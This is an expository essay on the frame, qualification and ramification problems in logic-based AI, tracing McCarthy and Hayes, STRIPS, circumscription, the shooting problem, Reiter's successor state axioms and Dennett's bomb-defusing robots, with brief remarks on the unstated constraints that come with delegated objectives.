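# The frame and qualification problems, and what they imply for the unstated constraints of delegated objectives

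## What are the frame problem and the qualification problem?

The frame problem and the qualification problem arise when describing actions to a machine that reasons by logic. The frame problem is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The qualification problem is that nobody can list in advance all the conditions, called qualifications, that must hold for a real action to have its usual result. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), encountered both while working out how a program might plan. McCarthy named the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977).

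Both problems concern what a description leaves out, so they may bear on how people instruct AI systems. A person who gives a system a goal and lets it choose the actions has given it a delegated objective. That person nearly always has further requirements for how the system may pursue the goal but doesn't express them. These are unstated constraints. Whether they are instances of the frame problem or the qualification problem depends on what the two problems originally were. The meaning of "frame problem" in particular has changed. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) traces how a label for a technical annoyance in one formalism came to cover much broader objections to computational models of the mind.

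### Situations, fluents and actions

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a course of action will reach its goal. It would hold sentences in a formal logic about the present state of the world, its goal and the effects of various actions. It would then search for a course of action that must reach the goal according to those sentences, and carry it out. They split the work into a heuristic part, finding the proof, and an epistemological part, having the right facts in a form from which a proof exists. Their paper deals only with the epistemological part. To set aside the search for proofs, they imagined a program that only checks proofs an experimenter gives it. The failure they went on to describe would therefore remain even if the program reasoned faster or better.

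Their formalism, the situation calculus, consists mainly of situations, fluents and actions. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so the program only ever has some facts about it. A fluent is a fact or quantity that can change between situations, such as "it is raining in Edinburgh". Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, which for the simplest fluents is true or false. Actions lead from one situation to another, and *result*(*p*, *a*, *s*) is the situation that comes about when person *p* does action *a* in situation *s*.

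In Lormand's example of how these fit together, someone can press a lamp's switch or sell the lamp. The two fluents of interest are whether the lamp is lit and who owns it.

| Action | Is the lamp lit? | Who owns the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | Changes | Stays the same |
| Sell the lamp | Stays the same | Changes |

Anyone describing the lamp would say that pressing the switch lights it and that selling it changes its owner. Few would add that pressing the switch does not change the owner, or that selling the lamp does not turn it off. A frame axiom is a statement of this kind: it says that a given action leaves a given fluent, or changeable property, as it was. People manage without frame axioms, but a program that reasons only by deduction needs one to conclude that the lamp still belongs to the same person after it is lit.

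### The telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes discovered the need for frame axioms in a plan with only two steps. A caller wants to talk to a friend whose number he does not know, so he looks the number up in the telephone book and then dials it. They wrote down the premises that seemed to be required, which in plain words are these:

1. The caller has a telephone book.
2. The friend's number is in it.
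3. If a person has a telephone book and looks up someone whose number is in it, then after the lookup the person knows that number.
4. If someone is at home and a person has a telephone, then after the person dials that number the two are in conversation.
5. The friend is at home.
6. The object named Telephone is a telephone.
7. The caller has that object.

Premises 1, 2, 5 and 7 are about the starting situation. From the first three it follows that the caller knows the number once he has looked it up. The proof fails at the next step, which applies premise 4 to the dialling. Premise 4 requires the friend to be at home and the caller to have a telephone after the lookup. Premises 5 and 7 establish these facts only for the situation before the lookup, and no premise guarantees that they still hold afterward. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion holds in every case that the premises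 allow, and these seven premises allow a case in which looking up the number makes the telephone disappear or the friend leave home.

To repair the proof, McCarthy and Hayes rewrote the third premise. In the new version, a lookup gives the caller the number and also leaves the friend where he was and the caller with everything he already had. The proof then works, but they called the additions "quite ad hoc".

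The repair covers one action and a couple of fluents. If the caller wanted to ring a second friend afterwards, the proof would stall again, because no premise establishes that the second friend stays at home while the caller looks up the first, or that the caller still has the telephone after dialling. McCarthy and Hayes remarked that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write down *mn* such conditions. This is an upper limit, since actions do change some fluents. If each action changes *k* fluents, the number of frame axioms is *n*(*m* − *k*). For the lamp, this is two. For a household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, where each action changes five fluents, it is 99,500, compared with 500 statements of actual effects.

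Nobody involved doubted that telephones survive lookups. The difficulty was how to express what everybody knows, and McCarthy kept to that reading. In his later glossary of logical AI, *A Lot of Concepts*, the frame problem is to express the effects of events without having to state, for every event, which fluents it does not affect. The name comes from the first remedy that he and Hayes suggested in 1969. They would attach a number of fluents to a "frame" and describe each action by the ones it changes, with all the others presumed unchanged. (Marvin Minsky's "frames", which are stock patterns for familiar kinds of situation, are a different idea. McCarthy complained in 1977 that the shared word had confused matters.)

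McCarthy warned in 1977 that presuming everything else stays the same cannot always be right, because one can describe the same state in different coordinates. For example, one description of two chairs in a row gives the position of each chair, and another gives the position of the left-hand chair and the gap between the two. If someone pushes the left-hand chair half a metre and everything else in the first description stays the same, the right-hand chair has not moved. If everything else in the second description stays the same, the gap has not changed, so the right-hand chair must have moved too. What counts as "everything else" depends on the choice of fluents, which has to be made before any rule about leaving them unchanged can apply.

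### As many difficulties as one wishes

The qualification problem already appears, without its name, in the next section of the 1969 paper. McCarthy and Hayes had assumed that a person who looks up a number will know it, and that a person who dials it will reach the friend. They now listed seven ways in which this can fail:

- The page with the number may be missing.
- The caller may be blind.
- Someone may have inked out the number.
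- The telephone company may have printed it wrongly.
- The friend may have got a telephone only recently.
- The telephone system may be out of order.
- The friend may suddenly be incapacitated.

The first five difficulties make the lookup fail, and the last two make the call fail. One can deal with any of them by adding a condition to the relevant premise, such as that the caller can see. But McCarthy and Hayes observed that they could think of "as many additional difficulties as we wish", so it is impractical to rule out each one separately.

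Listing every qualification is harder than listing every frame axiom. Once the actions and fluents are chosen, *mn* is finite, and someone could in principle write down every frame axiom. A list of qualifications could never be finished, because the next exception may involve something the vocabulary has no word for.

Adding qualifications also makes the frame problem larger. Suppose premise 4 gains the condition that the telephone system is working. The proof now requires the system to be working after the lookup, so it needs premises stating that the system works at the start and that looking up a number does not break it. This one qualification introduces a new fluent, and every action that leaves the fluent unchanged now needs a frame axiom to that effect.

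McCarthy and Hayes suggested that a program could conclude that the call will "probably" succeed if it has no statement to the contrary, such as one that the telephone system is broken. They warned that this idea was very tentative and might prove useless. They were more confident that the problem itself, the impossibility of naming everything that might go wrong, was important for artificial intelligence. They also remarked that many of the cases that had led them to introduce frames might be handled in a similar way, an early hint that the two problems were related.

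### The rowboat

McCarthy returned to the matter in 1977, in a list of things a robot would have to know to reach its goals. His example was an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowboat that seats two. If there are ever more cannibals than missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. How can all six get across?

The puzzle doesn't explain how people use boats to cross rivers, so a program must draw that from common knowledge. McCarthy tried to write this knowledge down as a rule. If a boat is at one point on the shore, things enter it, someone propels it to another point on the shore, and the things get out, then they will be at the second point. He judged this too rigid to be true, since a rowboat may leak or have no oars. Even if those two conditions are added, a critic can demand another, such as that no passing hawk drops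 a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat, or bring up some other event that no one has ever thought of. According to McCarthy, we want to say that one can cross in the boat unless something prevents it.

If "something" in that formula is left open, the program must establish before each crossing that nothing prevents it. No finite set of checks can prove this, so at best the program can conjecture it. The qualification problem therefore has two parts, stating a rule with an open-ended exception and justifying its use. McCarthy proposed circumscription for both, a way of conjecturing that the only obstacles are those that the known facts imply. His glossary gives the example of boarding a commercial flight. It is easy to state that a passenger needs a ticket. The passenger must also be wearing clothes, but a sensible description leaves this out unless it comes up.

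In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a later paper on circumscription, McCarthy describes an "inventive dunce" who treats anything the puzzle does not exclude as possible. Asked for a solution, he proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle never mentions. Once the puzzler has ruled out bridges, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. Shown the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

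The standard computer solution reduces each state of the puzzle to three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The program then searches for a path from 331 to 000, which takes eleven crossings. McCarthy argued that this reduction does not follow from the English story, because it assumes that there is no other way across and that nothing is wrong with the boat. He thought it would be cheating to write these assumptions into the puzzle, since people do not need to be told them. He added that the only wording without gaps might amount to the three-number version spelled out in English.

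McCarthy also suggested in 1977 that the frame problem may be a subcase of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the qualification problem might solve both. The telephone call makes this plausible. Taken literally, the repaired third premise is false, because the friend may well go out while the caller is turning the pages. A more accurate version is that the friend stays where he was unless something takes him elsewhere, which has the same form as the rule about the boat. On this view, a frame axiom is one more rule with an open-ended list of exceptions. McCarthy offered this only as a possibility, and said that the reduction had not been fully carried out.

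The ramification problem, which later writers often discuss alongside these two, is how to describe an action's indirect effects without listing each one. In Thielscher's example in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*, toggling a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the change in the light bulb should follow from a general law that connects them.

### What the two papers leave out

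Winslett (1988) reduces the frame problem to asking which facts remain true when someone performs an action, and the qualification problem to asking when it is reasonable to assume that an action will succeed. Delegation raises another question, which is whether the person who requested the task would object to how it is done. Suppose someone asks a caller to get hold of a friend. The caller could ring at three in the morning, or borrow a neighbour's telephone without permission. Either plan might come with a complete proof that he still has the telephone after looking up the number, that the line works and that the friend picks up, but the proof would not cover whether the person who made the request would object.

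The 1969 and 1977 papers are about what an action leaves unchanged and what it needs in order to work. They do not address what the person who wanted it done would object to, though they come close in a few places. While analysing the word "can", McCarthy and Hayes noticed that their account would not cover someone who says he cannot leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings, but they did not pursue the case. In a short entry on the logic of commands and obligations, their literature review includes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's objection to reading every command as "bring it about that" something is true. On that reading, "when *p*, do *q*" means "make 'if *p* then *q*' true", which one can obey by making sure that *p* never happens. Someone told to answer the telephone whenever it rings could comply by unplugging it. McCarthy and Hayes mention this as a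 problem for theories of commands and do not connect it with their own problem. In the 1977 paper, other people's desires appear at the top of McCarthy's list, but as facts that help a robot predict what those people will do. For the rest of the list, he assumed that other people are either absent or behave like machines with known inputs and outputs.

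## How did logic-based AI handle what its action descriptions left out?

McCarthy and Hayes left both problems open, with a few tentative remarks about frames and about what will "probably" happen. Over the following decades, researchers proposed several ways for a program to draw conclusions about what an action's description leaves out. Each lets the program make an assumption, usually that unmentioned facts stay the same or that unmentioned obstacles are absent. The proposals differ in how they express the assumption and in how it can go wrong.

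### Lists of changes

STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, takes the most direct approach. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, present it as a response to the explosion of axioms in earlier planners, which relied on theorem proving. STRIPS keeps a list of the facts that currently hold, and each action has conditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. If the conditions are met, the program makes those deletions and additions and leaves all other facts unchanged.

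This makes frame axioms unnecessary. For the telephone call, the list would begin with the facts that the caller has the book and the telephone and that the friend is at home. Looking up the number deletes nothing and adds the fact that the caller knows the number. When the program comes to the dialling, the facts about the telephone and the friend are still on the list, because no action has removed them. This also greatly reduces computation. For a household robot with 1,000 fluents, an action that changes five of them takes five edits, and the program never examines the other 995. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy, a name it takes from Drew McDermott.

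STRIPS builds the assumption that everything else persists into its update procedure, so no sentence expresses it. STRIPS therefore avoids McCarthy and Hayes's question of how to express persistence in logic. It also has trouble when facts depend on one another. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's position. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon's recorded position is now wrong, because nobody put the spoon on the list of changes.

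Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) shows the same fault formally. In its example, under a general law, a potato in a car's tail pipe always clogs the pipe. A STRIPS-style rule for inserting the potato deletes "no potato in the pipe" and adds "potato in the pipe". Applied to a car in good order, the rule produces a state with a potato in an unclogged pipe, which the law rules out. Someone could add "the pipe is clogged" to the rule, but would then have to do the same for every indirect effect of every action, which is the ramification problem. According to Vo and Foo, STRIPS often cannot express what people know about a domain that has such laws, simultaneous actions or observations at different times.

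### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy wanted to express the assumption itself in logic, but classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never takes away a conclusion. He explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that this is because a proof from some premises is also a proof from those premises together with any others. But in ordinary reasoning, someone who expects to cross a river in a rowboat will drop that expectation on hearing that the boat leaks, even though the news contradicts nothing he had heard before. Reasoning is nonmonotonic if it lets a person or program withdraw conclusions when new facts arrive.

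McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, set out in 1980 how to get this effect. Suppose some facts *K* mention a property *P*. Circumscribing *P* in *K* adds the conjecture that the only things with property *P* are those that must have it, given *K*. Formally, for any property Φ that one cares to substitute:

[*K*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*))] → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

*K*(Φ) is the facts with Φ written in place of *P*. The formula means that if Φ fits everything the facts require of *P*, and everything with Φ also has *P*, then nothing has *P* without having Φ. In McCarthy's simplest example, the facts are that *a*, *b* and *c* are blocks. Let Φ be the property of being *a*, *b* or *c*. Φ fits the facts, and everything that has it is a block, so by the formula *a*, *b* and *c* are the only blocks. If someone adds the fact that *d* is a block, Φ no longer fits and the conclusion no longer follows.

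In another of his examples, the only fact given is that *a* or *b* is a block, and circumscription lets us conclude that either *a* is the only block or *b* is. When two ways of satisfying the facts are equally economical, circumscription does not choose between them.

For the rowboat, the property to circumscribe is preventing the crossing. This requires treating "something that prevents the use of the boat" as a kind of thing that exists, like boats and rivers. McCarthy expected philosophers to dislike this. He challenged anyone who hoped to do without such things to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their own formalism.

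He also considered the alternative of treating a bridge or a sea monster as merely improbable. He objected that people settle on the normal interpretation of a story before these possibilities occur to them, so they have nothing yet to assign a probability to. This may not rule out using probabilities to check that interpretation, but it explains why he wanted a separate method for reaching it.

McCarthy noted that when a reasoner uses circumscription to conclude that the boat is usable, the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has "taken into account" all the relevant facts. In a puzzle, convention guarantees this. If six people at a real riverbank asked for help crossing, he thought, one would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis and might look for more facts before acting on it.

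By the mid-1980s McCarthy had extended the method to the frame problem. He replaced all the frame axioms with a single one, which says that if a fact holds in a situation and is not abnormal with respect to an event, it still holds after the event. A fact is abnormal in this sense if something about the event makes it stop being true. Being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep, and the person writing the axioms has to state this. For the countless pairs that nobody mentions, such as being awake and eating breakfast, the default under circumscription is that there is no abnormality.

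### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, checked whether this works on a very small story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person who was alive at the start. They used four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, then shooting kills the person, and being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot.
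4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event persists through it.

Nothing of interest happens during the waiting, so no axiom lists anything as abnormal with respect to it. The person should be dead at the end. A model of the axioms is a complete way things could go without breaking any of them, and it is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities. Circumscription allows a conclusion only if it is true in every minimal model, and this story has two minimal models.

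| Moment | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive, with respect to the shot | Being loaded, with respect to the wait |

In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and the shot does nothing. This breaks none of the axioms. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded after the loading. After the wait, it is either still loaded or not. If it is, axiom 3 makes being alive abnormal with respect to the shot. If it is not, then by axiom 4 being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to the wait. So every model has at least one abnormality. The two models in the table have exactly one each, so both are minimal. A program can therefore prove only that the person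 is either alive or dead at the end of the story.

Hanks and McDermott traced the two models to two orders of reasoning. Anyone who starts at the beginning, and assumes at each event that things are normal until an axiom forces an exception, arrives at the intended model. Working backward gives the other one. Suppose that being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shot. Then by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded when it went off, so it must have lost its load during the wait. Circumscription compares only sets of abnormalities, and the order of events plays no part in the comparison. (Minimising abnormality is a way of choosing what to believe about the world. Telling an agent to change as little as it can is a separate idea.)

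Default logic, which Raymond Reiter had published in 1980, and a nonmonotonic logic of McDermott's own produced the same two outcomes as circumscription. An obvious repair was to prefer the model in which abnormalities come as late as possible, a criterion that Yoav Shoham had named chronological minimality. It gives the right answer for the gun, because the shot comes after the wait. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that it would be doubtful if several years passed between the wait and the shot, because one would then reasonably expect the gun no longer to be loaded.

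Other repairs kept circumscription but changed what it could vary. Vo and Foo count Andrew Baker's 1989 repair among the successful ones. In McCarthy's version, minimizing abnormalities can change which facts hold in a situation. Baker instead let it change which situation an action leads to, and added axioms ensuring that every possible combination of facts occurs in some situation. One of those situations therefore has a live person facing a loaded gun, whatever happens during the wait. The abnormality of the shot in that situation is unavoidable, so a gun that unloads itself adds an abnormality without removing one. Vo and Foo conclude from the extra axioms that circumscription works only when someone designs it carefully for the domain.

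Circumscription was supposed to be a simple extension of logic that would minimise abnormality correctly in any domain. Hanks and McDermott had already argued that once someone had to choose the kind of minimisation to suit the problem, that choice was the real theory, and writing it as a circumscription axiom added little. That seems right for the gun example, where everyone knew beforehand that the person dies and judged each repair by whether it gave that result. In a domain where nobody knew the answer, the method could not be checked this way.

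### One axiom per fluent

Reiter's solution of 1991 does without minimisation altogether. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, explain it with the fluent "broken". Suppose that a person writes down every way in which an object can become broken or stop being broken:

- Dropping a fragile object breaks it.
- Exploding a bomb next to an object breaks it.
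- Repairing an object makes it not broken.

Nothing in these three statements settles what happens to a cracked vase when someone goes for a walk. Reiter's next step is a completeness assumption, namely that the list contains all the causes. If an object goes from unbroken to broken, then someone must have dropped it when it was fragile or exploded a bomb beside it. If it goes from broken to unbroken, someone must have repaired it. The statements and the assumption together are equivalent to one formula, the successor state axiom for the fluent. In general form, for a fluent *F*, objects *x*, an action *a* and a situation *s* in which *a* is possible:

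*F*(*x*, *do*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*x*, *a*, *s*) ∨ [*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*x*, *a*, *s*)]

Here *do*(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*, γ⁺ is the condition under which the action makes *F* true, and γ⁻ is the condition under which it makes *F* false. So the fluent is true afterward if and only if the action makes it true, or it was true already and the action does not make it false. For "broken", this comes to the following. After action *a*, object *x* is broken if and only if:

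- *a* is dropping *x*, and *x* is fragile; or
- *a* is exploding a bomb that is next to *x*; or
- *x* was already broken, and *a* is not repairing *x*.

Going for a walk is not a drop, an explosion or a repair, so it doesn't change whether a vase is broken. The program can prove this by ordinary deduction if it also has premises that actions with different names are different actions. Otherwise, "going for a walk" might be another name for dropping the vase.

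The same method settles the shooting story. By the four axioms, loading is the only event that affects whether the gun is loaded, so the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was loaded before. Waiting therefore leaves it loaded. The person is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun, so he is dead at the end. The axioms rule out the model in which the gun unloads itself. Hanks and McDermott's story was hard for a method that had to work out which changes were exceptional. Reiter's method avoids that difficulty by requiring a person to list the changes in advance.

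### Counting the axioms

For a domain with 10 actions and 40 fluents, the saving looks like this:

| What someone has to write | Number |
|---|---|
| Frame axioms, by the 1969 count | Up to 10 × 40 = 400 |
| Frame axioms, by Reiter's count | Up to 2 × 10 × 40 = 800 |
| Successor state axioms and precondition axioms | 40 + 10 = 50 |

Reiter's count is twice McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 count because he counted staying true and staying false separately. McCarthy and Hayes counted one condition for each pair of an action and a fluent, stating that the action leaves the fluent's value unchanged. For a fluent that is simply true or false, the usual logical form needs one axiom for a broken object that stays broken and another for an intact object that stays intact. Edwin Pednault's 1989 scheme, on which Reiter built, generates frame axioms in these pairs. The doubling therefore comes from how the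 axioms are written, not from a more complicated domain.

Subtracting the pairs in which the action affects the fluent does not help much either, because most effects are conditional. Dropping an object can break it, but one still needs a frame axiom to conclude that dropping one vase leaves the others intact, or that dropping a cushion does not break it.

The 50 axioms are one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, which gives the conditions under which the action is possible. This count excludes the axioms stating that different action names refer to different actions. Ten actions make 45 pairs of names, but these axioms all have the same form, and a program can generate them without any knowledge of the domain.

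The 40 successor state axioms are shorter in total than the 800 axioms they replace. Brachman and Levesque (2003) explain in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that each successor state axiom is only about as long as the list of actions that can change its fluent. If each of the 10 actions affects two fluents, the 40 axioms together cover 20 cases of an action affecting a fluent and omit the other 380 action-fluent pairs. If most actions affected most fluents, the axioms would be long, but there would also be much less persistence to describe.

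### What "sometimes" covers

Reiter's title calls his solution simple "(sometimes)". The qualifier reflects several assumptions, mainly that the list of causes is complete. In the encyclopedia's example of an incomplete list, painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position, so a successor state axiom for colour would mention only painting. If someone then moves an object into a pot of paint, a program using the axiom will prove that its colour has not changed. With circumscription, one could add the fact that this move changes the colour, and the old conclusion would lapse. But successor state axioms belong to ordinary monotonic logic, so the added fact contradicts the axiom, and a person has to rewrite it.

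The method also assumes that no general laws connect fluents, such as the law that a potato in a tail pipe clogs it. Bacchus and colleagues explain that these laws can have hidden effects that are missing from a seemingly complete list. Fangzhen Lin and Reiter later worked some such laws into the axioms in advance, which partly removed this limit. Brachman and Levesque show a different difficulty with tossing a coin, whose effect, "heads or tails", does not fit the form that Reiter's derivation needs. Bacchus and colleagues get around this for a robot that tries to advance a certain distance and may go slightly too far. They treat the attempt as a choice among many exact advances, each with a definite result, where the robot does not know which one it has carried out.

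The basic language that Brachman and Levesque describe has no unobserved actions by other agents and no unnamed events, so nothing happens between the lookup and the dialling unless it is in the sequence of actions under consideration. In the telephone example, a program could now prove that the friend is still at home when the caller dials, using an axiom that he stays there until he does something listed as leaving. But the proof would hold only for the sequence "look up the number, then dial". If the friend left while the caller was looking up the number, the sequence would be a different one, and the proof would not apply to it.

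Vo and Foo name the two large assumptions behind solutions of this kind. "Domain omniscience" is the assumption that a fluent changes only if the reasoner knows of an action that could change it, which describes Reiter's completeness assumption quite well. "Action omniscience" is the assumption that actions always succeed, which sets aside the qualification problem.

### The potato in the tail pipe

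Reiter's method needs a precondition axiom for each action. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. The "only if" is correct, since the robot does need all three conditions, but the "if" amounts to a claim that nothing else can prevent the pickup. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2010) describes an agent that is assumed to be able to buy coffee from a machine whenever it has a token, but cannot when its arm is rusty and stuck.

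A completeness assumption is much less reasonable for the qualification problem than for the frame problem. People know most of a domain's frame axioms, and the only trouble was the labour of writing them out, which successor state axioms remove. But nobody has a complete list of qualifications to abbreviate, so assuming that the list is complete assumes away the problem McCarthy had named.

The remaining approach is McCarthy's default assumption that an action will work unless there is reason to think otherwise. Thielscher showed that its straightforward version fails in nearly the same way as the persistence axiom did for the gun. In one example, someone puts a potato in a car's tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. Each action normally works, but the engine will not start with a potato in the pipe. Common sense expects the potato to go in and the engine to fail.

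If a program minimises the number of failures across the whole story, it finds two minimal models, each with one failure. In one, the potato goes into the tailpipe and the engine fails to start. In the other, the potato is unexpectedly too heavy to lift, so it never goes in and the engine starts. The engine's failure has a cause in the story and the potato's weight does not, but a rule that only minimises failures ranks the two models equally.

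Thielscher's remedy was to treat an action's disqualification as a fluent and apply the default only to the starting situation. At the start, the program assumes that no action is disqualified and that no abnormal circumstance, such as a clogged pipe or a heavy potato, is present. After that, disqualification persists or changes like any other fluent. Putting the potato in clogs the pipe, which disqualifies starting the engine. Since the program compares models only by their abnormalities at the start, it rejects the one with the heavy potato, which is abnormal from the outset. The engine's failure does not count against the other model, because the first action causes it.

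Thielscher's approach also handles some cases that chronological minimality gets wrong. Suppose the car is parked in a neighbourhood where someone puts potatoes in tail pipes. After a wait, there may be one in the car's pipe. A method that assumes there is no obstacle unless it can prove one will predict that the engine starts, whereas Thielscher's sensibly draws no conclusion.

The program can also work backward from a failure. Suppose the known causes of an engine not starting are a clogged pipe, an empty tank, a low battery and an engine fault. If the engine does not start even though the pipe is clear and the tank has petrol, the program concludes that the battery is low or the engine is faulty. A person must have supplied the list of causes, which Thielscher describes as all the causes to the best of the agent's knowledge.

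Thielscher then considered observations that this knowledge cannot explain. An engine might fail to start, then start after the driver has waited a while, even though waiting changes none of the fluents in the description. No cause on the list can account for this, because any of them would have persisted through the wait, so on its own the theory would contradict the observations. He added a category of "miraculous" disqualifications, each tied to the sequence of actions after which it occurred, and let the program use them only when no ordinary explanation works. They prevent the contradiction but explain nothing, and he took them as a sign that our knowledge of the world is only partial.

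Vo and Foo raised another difficulty with any scheme that represents only whether an action is possible. If someone fires a loaded gun at a person in a bulletproof jacket, there is a loud noise and the cartridge is emptied, but the person survives. The jacket prevents only one effect of the shooting. A reasoner may therefore need default assumptions for each effect of each action, rather than one assumption per action. Vo and Foo proposed a different kind of nonmonotonic reasoning, based on weighing arguments for and against a conclusion. Their complaint that earlier researchers had largely ignored the qualification problem helped make the case for this approach. But Varzinczak, who proposed no solution, wrote that the problem's difficulty was widely acknowledged, and for that reason he did not rely on any solution to it in his own work.

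### Who completed the list

The encyclopedia describes the frame problem "in its technical guise" as "more-or-less solved". It adds that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects, and that several now do so well enough for logic-based AI. Bacchus and colleagues mention a mail-delivery program written in GOLOG, a programming language based on this theory of action, that ran on two kinds of robot. Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025) still teaches the formalism as a way of reasoning about discrete change.

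These successes are in domains where somebody has chosen the fluents, named the actions and written down what each action changes. Bacchus and colleagues explicitly assume that the person describing the domain has "succeeded in writing down all the effect axioms". The formula then correctly yields all the facts about what stays the same, but it cannot find a cause that the person missed.

Varzinczak's coffee machine example shows how such a description can turn out to be wrong in use. The agent is wrong about an action's effect when it believes that buying a coffee always gives it a hot drink, and the machine runs out of cups and pours the coffee through the shelf. It is wrong about what the action leaves unchanged when it believes that the machine will still work for the next customer, and then sees it go out of order just after someone else's purchase. It is wrong about what the action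 requires when it believes that a token is enough to buy a coffee, and there is a blackout. For all three, Varzinczak offers a method for revising the description afterwards, with as few changes as possible, so that the people who maintain it can account for what they failed to foresee.

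## Is the difficulty one of notation, or of knowing what is relevant?

Logic-based AI produced methods that work after somebody has chosen the fluents and listed what changes them. From the late 1970s, several philosophers argued that this preparation was the hard part and that better notation did not make it easier. They called it the frame problem too, which annoyed some of the people who had worked on the original problem.

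The frame problem, read narrowly, is how to write down concisely what an action leaves unchanged. On the wide reading, it is how an agent picks out the few things it knows that matter to what it is doing. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the wide version as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to relevance that varies with context.

### Three robots and a bomb

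The best-known case for the wide reading is a story in Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 has its spare battery in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, and pulls out the wagon holding the battery before the bomb goes off. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. R1D1 considers pulling out the wagon. It has proved that this will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb explodes.

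So the designers devise a way of tagging consequences as relevant or irrelevant, and install it in R2D1. They find R2D1 sitting outside the room. When they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences and putting each one on a list as soon as it finds it, and the bomb goes off again.

R1 has the same fault as STRIPS, a planner that changes only the facts an action mentions. R1D1 avoids that fault by examining non-effects one at a time, but there is no time to do that. R2D1 has to examine a consequence before it can label it relevant or irrelevant, so labeling saves no work. Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, explains that logic makes this hard to avoid because axioms only permit further conclusions. A program given axioms about relevance still derives every useless theorem, plus "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Dennett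 wanted a system that ignores most of what it knows without first looking through it.

Dennett also argued that better knowledge would not solve R1D1's problem. If the robot knew the exact probability of every effect it could detect, it would know that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It needs the last of these facts, but the probability does not distinguish that fact from the others. Dennett concluded that the frame problem is different from the problem of induction, which concerns what justifies our beliefs about the future, because an agent could have all the right beliefs and still fail to find the relevant one in time.

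Ordinary competence involves the same feat. When Dennett makes himself a midnight snack, he relies on friction to keep the turkey between the slices of bread as he carries the plate. He knows that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, that he can't spread mayonnaise with the hand holding the jar, and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. He does not think people store such facts one by one, since there are trillions of them, or derive them from a few axioms, since most of them do not follow from one another. But if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive, he would have acted differently. He infers that he must somehow be using this information, because otherwise his sensible behaviour would be "sheer luck or magic".

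### Anything might bear on anything

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor offered a reason why this is so hard to program. His *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) contrasts perception with thought. Perception is "encapsulated", meaning that it draws on a limited store of information and ignores whatever else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, even to someone who knows they are equal. Thought, by contrast, can draw on anything the person knows. A chess player's next move depends on the position, but also on whether he is trying to win, trying to lose or fooling around, and on what he believes his opponent believes about him. Fodor compares thinking with scientific discovery, in which evidence from an apparently unrelated field can turn out to matter.

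Suppose a robot has acted and must decide which of its beliefs to re-examine. A local rule, such as "after moving an object, check whatever was resting on it", handles the spoon in the teacup. But if any belief may bear on any other, every such rule will leave something out. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, gives an example with Dennett's wagon. If the air outside the room were −100°C, cold enough to freeze the bomb, pulling the wagon out would be safe, so the temperature would matter even though the robot had ignored it. A robot that tried to allow for everything of this kind would never act. Fodor called this Hamlet's problem, "when to stop thinking".

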